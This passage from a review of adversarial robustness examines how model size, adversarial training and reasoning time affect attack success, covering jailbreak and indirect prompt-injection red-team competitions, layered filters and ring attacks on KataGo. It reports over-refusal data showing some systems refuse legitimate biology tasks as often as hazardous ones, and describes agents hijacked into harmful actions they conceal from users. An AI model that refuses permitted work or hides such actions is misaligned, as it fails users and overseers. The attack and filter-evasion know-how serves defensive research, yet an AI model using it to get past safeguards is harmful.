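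Each attack was an automated search for a short piece of text that would change the model's answer when added to the input. One search tried random additions, and the other two used the results of earlier attempts to guide later ones. As in the image studies, an attack counted only if the model had answered correctly beforehand.

The effect of size varied widely by task. On IMDB, the guided attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The word-length task is a particularly clear case of average performance improving with size while worst-case performance did not. Accuracy on unattacked inputs rose from about 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, but size made no difference to robustness.

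The results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Size seemed to help on IMDB and on judging harmfulness but not on spam, and the helpfulness results were unclear. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the smallest Qwen2.5 model is already quite large. Howe and colleagues suspect that the enormous training set also contributed, since larger models had generated much of it.

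In some other experiments, the larger model also did worse. In several runs for *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), the largest model in a family lost more accuracy under attack than the smaller ones. Among three reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion. These comparisons are small, but they make the spam result less likely to be a fluke.

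The refusal task was the exception, with attack success falling steadily as the Qwen2.5 chat models grew. Howe and colleagues think the larger models had learned more from their developers' safety training. That is plausible, but they did not run the refusal task on versions without safety training. The smallest model also refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest, so the smallest may have come close to complying with many of the requests it refused.

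A newer experiment shows how much the benefit of model size depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needed for a 50% chance of success against three Qwen2.5 chat models. One attack was an adaptive search that used the model's internals, and another drew on a stock of ready-made rewordings.

| Model size (parameters) | Adaptive search: operations needed (trillions) | Adaptive search: success within ten steps | Ready-made attacks: operations needed (trillions) | Ready-made attacks: success within ten steps |
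|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The compute needed for the adaptive search rose twentyfold, but most of that increase comes from running a larger model, not from greater robustness. The largest model is fourteen times the size of the smallest, so each step of the search takes about fourteen times as much compute. Attack success rates are a better measure of resistance, and they barely changed for the attacks that use little compute.

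The same team also compared versions of a single model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. All had 8 billion parameters, so size could not explain the differences. The adaptive search always succeeded against the version with no safety training. Its success rate fell to 31% after the model was trained on examples of good answers, then rose to 54% after two further stages, which used preference comparisons and reinforcement learning. In another model, with 4 billion parameters, training aimed specifically at safety lowered the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack that used a second AI to rewrite requests, but raised it from 36% to 67% for the adaptive search. At these sizes, changes in training affected the results about as much as a fourteenfold change in size did.

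### Larger models and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. They made the attacks stronger from round to round because the models soon resisted the weaker ones.

On several tasks, five rounds of training on attacked examples cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved, whereas the CLIP model lost almost 12 points on unaltered pictures when researchers retrained it this way. Larger models learned more from each attacked example and needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computation in total because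 each round used more. Models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

For value extrapolation, it matters more whether this protection carries over to attacks that were not part of the training. It carried over to longer runs of the same search and to a weaker type of search. For larger models, it also carried over when the added text came 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, while small models improved much more slowly on that test or stopped improving. When the added text came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. Moving the text from the end to the beginning seems a minor change to a person, but it removed most of the protection the models had gained from training. The researchers ran that test only once for each model because of its cost.

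Larger models did not always transfer robustness better from one attack to another. After training on random additions, the small models became somewhat more resistant to the guided search, whose success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. The large models gained less. Howe and colleagues suggest that the small models had been making crude mistakes that even random examples could correct.

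#### The balance between attack and defence

Attackers can also spend more. In these experiments, the success rate rose smoothly with the computation put into the search, and Howe and colleagues describe the relationship in terms of odds. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ is the attacker's computation, then

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and attack. Suppose that $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. Ten times as much computation would multiply the odds by ten and raise the success rate to about 9%. A smaller $a$ means that extra effort buys the attacker less. Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, though one of the guided searches gained more from extra effort against larger models on the spam task.

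Since both sides benefit from computation, the researchers asked who gains if both spend more. They measured how much an attacker had to spend to reach a 2% success rate on one input, and plotted this against how much the defender had spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on the plot corresponds to

$$A=c\,D^{s}$$

Here $D$ is the defender's spending, $A$ is the attacker's, $s$ is the slope of the line, and $c$ sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling $D$ would double $A$, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would still succeed 2% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by only 1.41, so an attacker who doubles their spending succeeds more than 2% of the time. All the slopes in the study were below 1, so attackers gained when both sides increased their spending at the same rate and the model stayed the same size.

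The defender can also switch to a larger model. The lines for larger models sit higher and further to the left, so the attacker needs more compute to overcome a given amount of adversarial training. Suppose a small model has $c=1$ and a large one has $c=3$, both with a slope of 0.5. If the defender uses 100 units of compute to train the small model, an attack needs 10 units. If the defender uses 400 units on the large model, an attack needs 60. The defender has used four times as much compute and the attacker needs six times as much, even though neither line has a slope above 1. These numbers are invented, but they show why Howe and colleagues think defence might eventually win if the lines keep moving this way as models grow.

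That condition is very uncertain. The plot leaves out the computation used to train the larger model in the first place, and the balance was worse for the defender when the attack differed from those used in training. On the other hand, a defender trains once, while the attacker in this plot uses more computation for each new input. More efficient ways of finding training attacks could also make the slopes steeper. The slope also matters for an AI that searches among its own plans, because a more capable system is likely to have more computation both for the search and for training its evaluator, so the computation for attack and defense would grow together.

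### Reasoning before answering

A language model can also write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tasks and no warning about the form of the attacks.

In the simplest experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Some attacks filled the passage with misleading examples, and others used a second AI that learned from its failed attempts. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for a given strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same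 happened in most tests where the model read a web page containing planted instructions.

Robustness also improved with reasoning time in more realistic tests. The team combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request, which is much closer to a worst-case measure than an average over all the jailbreaks. The score rose almost continuously with reasoning time. In another test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its rules without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning-time settings and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three in between. Doubling the attackers' work is useful, but it won't stop a determined attacker.

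Zaremba and colleagues also report several exceptions. More reasoning did not help when a second AI rewrote a harmful request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who becomes more reliable with more time to think but still cannot make a vague law clear. This limits what we can infer from the result about value extrapolation. In the arithmetic task, the right answer and the instruction to ignore the attacker were both completely clear, but it may be unclear what counts as a correct evaluation of a radically new option.

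Some other exceptions concern how the model uses its reasoning time. In some arithmetic tests, a little reasoning at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. One attack got o1-mini to reason less, which made it more vulnerable, though o1-preview mostly resisted. Attacks also succeeded more often when a model reasoned for much longer than was typical at a given setting. The researchers think it had become stuck in unproductive loops. Since attackers exploit single answers, average reasoning time is a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is on any one of them.

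#### When the reasoning itself is exposed

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated part of this work with twelve open models. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off or making the model continue. Longer reasoning helped the models ignore planted instructions. QwQ-32B ignored them about 35% of the time at the shortest limit and 75% at the longest. Longer reasoning also helped the models keep secrets contained in their instructions, but it made little difference against plainly harmful requests.

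All these figures count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues then checked whether forbidden material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, and the trend reversed. For one model with 14 billion parameters, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed clear of planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. A simple calculation explains why. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it should not, then the probability of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is at least

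$$1-(1-p)^{L}$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real leaks do not occur at a constant rate, so the formula illustrates the problem but does not predict its size.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a planted instruction that the model considers and rejects may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning does not remove all the risk, because some models can take actions while they reason. In a simulation, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, so this evidence is preliminary. Longer reasoning often improves the final answer, but it also gives the model more opportunities to do something harmful before it reaches that answer.

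#### Reasoning about inputs that the model misreads

Reasoning helped less against attacked images. On images made to attack other models, the image-reading version of o1 was wrong 46% of the time, and the most reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps only if the model can make sense of the attacked input, which it can do better when its training included something similar.

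The researchers tested this on three related models: one with no adversarial training, one with light training and one with heavy training. An attacker altered pictures to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. As a crude substitute for longer reasoning, the researchers repeated a sentence with the correct information up to five times in the prompt. When large pixel changes were allowed, the attack on the heavily trained model needed about 25 steps without the sentence and 63 with five repetitions. For the model with no adversarial training, the number of steps rose from 6 to 7. The lightly trained model gained little from the repetition when pixel changes were large, but it benefited when they were smaller, and so closer to those in its training.

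Actual step-by-step reasoning gave a less decisive result. On 200 attacked pictures, it raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for the model with no adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained model, and from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained model. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains were statistically significant, but with so few pictures, gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points are hard to tell apart. They also tested two much larger models without adversarial training on a harder version of the task. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the 90-billion-parameter model from 27% to 27.5% and that of the 72-billion-parameter model from 13% to 18%. Their size had evidently not given them what the other models gained from adversarial training.

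If this explanation is right, an AI that misunderstands a new option may not correct itself by thinking longer, because its reasoning starts from the misunderstanding. Reasoning would help most with options made of familiar parts.

Results for more recent models are still mixed. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested one type of attack and found that longer reasoning protected models in OpenAI's GPT family well but gave others weak or inconsistent protection. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) identified tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, even with no attacker. Most tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse did not show the same decline with longer reasoning, which is a good reason to consider model size and reasoning time separately.

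### What "scale alone does little" means

The claim that scale alone does little for worst-case robustness applies to models trained without attacked examples or safety training. The claim is that making such a model larger, or giving it more ordinary data, does not reliably reduce the success rate of an attack that adapts to the model and has a fixed number of search steps. Size made a great difference on IMDB but none on the word-length task. The best controlled evidence for language models stops at about 12 billion parameters, and today's leading models are probably far larger.

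The claim is false for models that receive adversarial training, since larger models learn more from each attacked example. On images, both larger models and more data raise robustness scores. The claim is also false if robustness means the total compute an attacker needs, because each attack step against a larger model takes more compute.

Larger models were also more robust to attacks that do not adapt to the model. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image classifiers on the same kinds of altered pictures, including ones with added noise, geometric patterns or pasted objects. The alterations' success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training images. The larger models tended to have more training data, so the two effects partly overlap. The alterations would have fooled few people, since six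 volunteers stayed above 93% accuracy on the geometric patterns even at the strongest setting. The researchers did not search for the alterations that would do the most damage to each classifier, so the result is closer to average-case robustness.

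## Red-team results for deployed language models

Most of the language models in the controlled experiments were small. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, have tested much larger ones, including many of the leading chatbots and agents. Their results are closer to real conditions but harder to interpret, because released systems differ in training, filters and many other ways besides size.

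Red teams often look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests of a given kind. They commonly report how much time or money they spent finding one.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The forbidden answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

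Some systems had nevertheless become much harder to break. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

The effort needed to break a model also depended on what the attacker asked for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Since this was the same model, its size and general ability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes it to companies' work on defending against a narrow set of requests. The time also varied between companies, with some of the latest systems taking about 30 minutes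 to break and others about five hours.

Expert time is a rough measure because it depends on the expert and on luck, and the 40-fold increase comes from a single pair of systems. But the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is so large that luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

### General ability as a predictor

If larger models were naturally harder to jailbreak, the most capable ones should stand out. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their leading models, so researchers instead compare robustness with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. UK AISI did this with data from a public competition and found an $R^2$ of 0.097. This statistic measures how well a straight line fits the points:

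$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the attack success rate against model $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the rate that the line predicts from the model's GPQA score, and $\bar{y}$ is the average rate across models. $R^2$ is 1 if the line predicts every model perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. An $R^2$ of 0.097 means that knowing a model's GPQA score removes about 10% of the squared error, so the typical error is only about 5% smaller. In the image studies, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on naturally shifted pictures far better than this, though those two tests are much more alike than answering science questions and resisting attacks.

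Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the competition in March and April 2025 with the institute's support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated workplace scenarios, and that over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

The organisers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. One attack per scenario made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks raised this to nearly 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on some model, so an attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly more robust. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and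 o4-mini, were similar in ability but very different in robustness.

Gray Swan ran another competition on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

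The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0.096, almost the same as in the earlier competition. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance ($p=0.3$). The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.74, a strong protective effect, to +0.29, a mild harmful one. Both competitions also concentrated on leading models, and a narrow range of ability tends to weaken the observed correlation. Scale could therefore still improve robustness, though the weak correlations suggest that something else matters more.

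Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the first and 4.8% against the second. Within the Claude family, robustness did rise with ability: the attack success rate was 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. This is perhaps the best sign in these data that scale helps, because models from one developer differ less in training. But *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a late-2026 ranking by the security company F5, places the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 above the larger Opus 5.

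The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find. Of the 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, between 44% and 81% succeeded against each of the other models, while none of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. Different companies' models evidently share some weaknesses.

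### Tests in the second half of 2026

The clearest evidence of strong safeguards comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested leading models from four companies on requests for help with five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers divided known jailbreaks into 67 components, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of the five areas.

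| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

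The second column gives the results without any jailbreak. The testers asked each question ten times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. These results were a very poor guide to performance under attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro was as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol without a jailbreak, but nearly half of the expert's combinations worked on Gemini and none worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The dollar figures depend on the method of calculation. The averages in the table divide the total spent on testing by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who screens each combination cheaply and then confirms that it works reliably. This cost was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas where random search succeeded. The models ranked the same under both methods.

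The expert's advantage matters for extrapolating human values because it shows how much the failure rate depends on how candidates are selected. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert chose combinations from experience of what tends to work, without tailoring them to either model. A search that learned from each model's responses would be even more selective.

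In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed the chance of a single jailbreak attempt succeeding as 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons for GPT-6.2 Astra, and as 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In a public competition of 24 models that ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The earlier competitions used different tasks and attackers, so comparing them with these figures cannot establish a trend.

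Low success rates can add up over repeated attempts, as they do for leaks in a model's reasoning. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 1.4% would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts, and a rate of 6.2% after about 11. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests may fail whatever an attacker tries, while others succeed repeatedly. In the prompt-injection competition, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scored scenarios.

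Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). If it measured only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score. One of the index's five tests checks whether a model still refuses under common attack techniques. The overall score therefore mixes typical performance with performance under attack, which makes it mostly useful for choosing a product. The index also tests closed models with their filters in place, but tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, with no added filters.

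### Robust models and guarded systems

A released chatbot is usually more than one model. Separate filters may block a request before the main model reads it, monitor the model's reasoning or stop its answer. An attack on such a system succeeds only if every layer fails:

$$P(\text{system fails})=P(\text{model complies})\times P(\text{filters miss}\mid\text{model complies})$$

Suppose a model complies with 40% of attacks and its filters miss 2% of the resulting answers, so the system fails on 0.8% of attacks. Another model might comply with 0.8% of attacks and have no filters. A red team would report the same success rate for both, although the first model itself complies with fifty times as many attacks.

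FAR.AI's results give some clues about which kind of robustness its tests measured. When Timm and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Claude Fable 5, its filters blocked every one before the model produced any text, so its perfect record on those requests is not evidence of the model's own judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked at least 80% of the biological and cyber requests but no more than 20% in the other areas, yet the system withstood the attacks in all five. In the other areas, either the model itself resisted the attacks or checks on its reasoning and answers caught them.

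In biology, the filters around the two weaker systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, blocked at least 97% and 80% of plain requests, respectively. Biology was also the only area where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. On explosives and cyber attacks, the filters blocked no plain requests to either model, and random search found universal jailbreaks for both. The filters probably account for much of this difference, though the developers may also have trained the models more carefully on biology.

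Filters can also change while the model stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards vary from day to day, and cites this as evidence that companies are adjusting the protections around the models. A red-team result therefore applies to the system as it was on the date of the test.

A high refusal rate also doesn't show that a system recognises danger well. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, built a test of 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard, and ran it on 16 set-ups. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that these set-ups refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The company has a commercial interest in fewer refusals,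 but the results suggest that some systems respond more to the topic of a request than to the harm it could do.

This distinction limits the use of red-team results as evidence about values. An AI that ranks its own plans relies on its evaluator's judgement. Its developers could add a second system to veto dangerous plans, much as they filter a chatbot's answers. This might prevent some disasters, but it would not correct the ranking of the plans that passed.

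### Whether strong safeguards have closed the gap

FAR.AI's finding that two systems resisted universal jailbreaks is based on a random sample of 1,000 combinations. If a proportion $p$ of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in the sample would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. The test therefore makes it unlikely that more than three combinations in 1,000 are universal jailbreaks, but with over 100 million possible combinations, 300,000 could still work. Most of these would presumably be minor variations on one another, and the expert's failure to find any makes such a large number less likely.

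The standard for success was also hard for an attacker to meet. A combination that worked on 40% of requests would not have counted, and the automated grader missed about 24% of the jailbroken answers that people found in a check of 600 responses. FAR.AI says in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the result is "not a certificate of safety". A cost of $14,000 would deter some criminals but not a government.

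More seriously, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the system under test, because these are expensive to run at scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems. In both the image and language experiments described earlier, adaptive attacks could succeed where ready-made ones failed. FAR.AI's test therefore does not measure the worst case, though it comes closer than a set of plain requests would.

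Other results from 2026 are less favourable to the defenders. The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that researchers at Cisco got past the biological-weapons safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Cisco's standard for success may have been looser than FAR.AI's, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic redeployed it on 1 July after addressing the problem. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

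The 2026 results weaken the view that developers can do little about the worst case. Attacks that easily break some leading systems now fail against others, and the best-defended systems now take experts hours to break instead of minutes. But these results are poor evidence that scale caused the improvement. UK AISI credits the gains mainly to the effort companies put into defences, and FAR.AI credits more than a year of investment in layered safeguards. Larger models may still make such work more effective, as Howe and colleagues found with adversarial training, but comparisons of released systems cannot separate the effect of scale from that of defensive work.

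The gains are also largest where developers knew what to defend against. People agree that a chatbot should not help with a biological weapon, so a company can collect examples, train filters on them and repair each failure that testers find. The model that took five hours to break on biological misuse took 10 minutes on other requests. If an AI were judging plans of a kind nobody had considered, this protection would cover only the mistakes its developers had anticipated.

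## The case of superhuman Go programs

Chatbots and image classifiers still make ordinary mistakes, so their failures under attack might only mean that they aren't good enough yet. Go programs are a better test because the best ones play far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

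### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program, and Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how it works. A neural network looks at a position and produces two main outputs: a value, which estimates the chance of winning, and a policy, which gives a probability to each promising move. A tree search then looks ahead. It follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, has the network score that position, and starts again from the top. At each of KataGo's own turns along the line, it follows the move $c$ with the highest total:

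$$V(c)+1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average score of the positions examined so far after move $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of tries across all available moves. The second term favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has tried one move 80 times, with an average score of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.5, and another 20 times, with an average score of 0.57 and a policy probability of 0.2. The totals are about 0.668 and 0.675, so the search tries the second move next. On the opponent's turns, it looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has tried most often.

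Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. One estimate put the 2022 version of KataGo at the level of a weak professional when it used no search, and above any human when it used 128 visits.

KataGo learns by playing against itself (self-play), starting from random moves and using no human games. After each game, training adjusts the value output towards the actual result and the policy output towards the moves the search favoured. The network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point, which helps training identify the part of the board the network misjudged.

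### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary started winning.

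The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. A simple rule against premature passing stopped this attack completely.

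The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program and found a different attack. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo using 4,096 visits, well above the number it needs to play at a superhuman level. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 when KataGo used 10 million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits. Training it took 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo, or about 10% by a later estimate.

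The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and on a public server it ranked with beginners. Ratings of playing strength rest on the assumption that a player who beats a champion will also beat a novice, so they can summarize average performance very well and still miss a weakness like this one.

#### The position KataGo misjudges

The adversary first makes a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a large ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones, often by capturing the small group inside, but its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until just before the adversary captures the whole ring.

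The ring itself seems to cause the error. Changing the colour of one stone can break the ring while leaving the score and the best next moves almost the same, yet KataGo's evaluation changes dramatically. Wu hypothesizes that information travels around the ring inside the network, and that the network doesn't detect when this information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and evaluate the group as safe.

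People can exploit this weakness without a computer's help. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can copy the strategy. The strategy also works against other leading Go programs.

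#### How far more search helps

Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost, each at the last point where it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten when its search was limited to 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits. So a longer search can correct the network's mistake, presumably because it sometimes reaches the capture, where the danger is obvious.

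The adversary could adapt to this. An early version, trained against KataGo with up to 256 visits, set traps that closed an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. For the final version, playing against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Each extra move multiplies the number of possible lines of play, so the search needs many more visits to reach the end of the trap. In five positions from other games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

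### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and later versions almost always beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether that defence and two others would hold against newly trained adversaries.

The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who began a small share of its self-play games, rising from 0.08% to a few tenths of a per cent, from examples of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer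 can relate distant points directly and so might be better at recognising a large ring.

| Defence | New attack | Attack's win rate, by KataGo's visits | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Example positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
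| Example positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

All three defences failed against new attacks, though some of the attacks worked only when KataGo searched relatively little. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks all used rings with different shapes or contents. A person who could defend against one of these would almost certainly be able to defend against the others, but what KataGo learned from one variation did not reliably carry over to the next.

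The repeated training made KataGo much better against attacks it had already seen. After each round, it beat the adversary it had just trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding enough attacks would take a lot of compute.

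Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The 467% in the table can be misleading because it includes the compute used to train the older adversary that the new one started from, and because the transformer had received much less training than KataGo. Adapting the adversary alone took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

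With more training, the transformer and a small convolutional network became stronger players but also more vulnerable to the ring attack. Their greater skill may not be the cause, because the adversaries had trained against strong programs and may have suited the later versions better. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that enough ordinary training would fix the problem.

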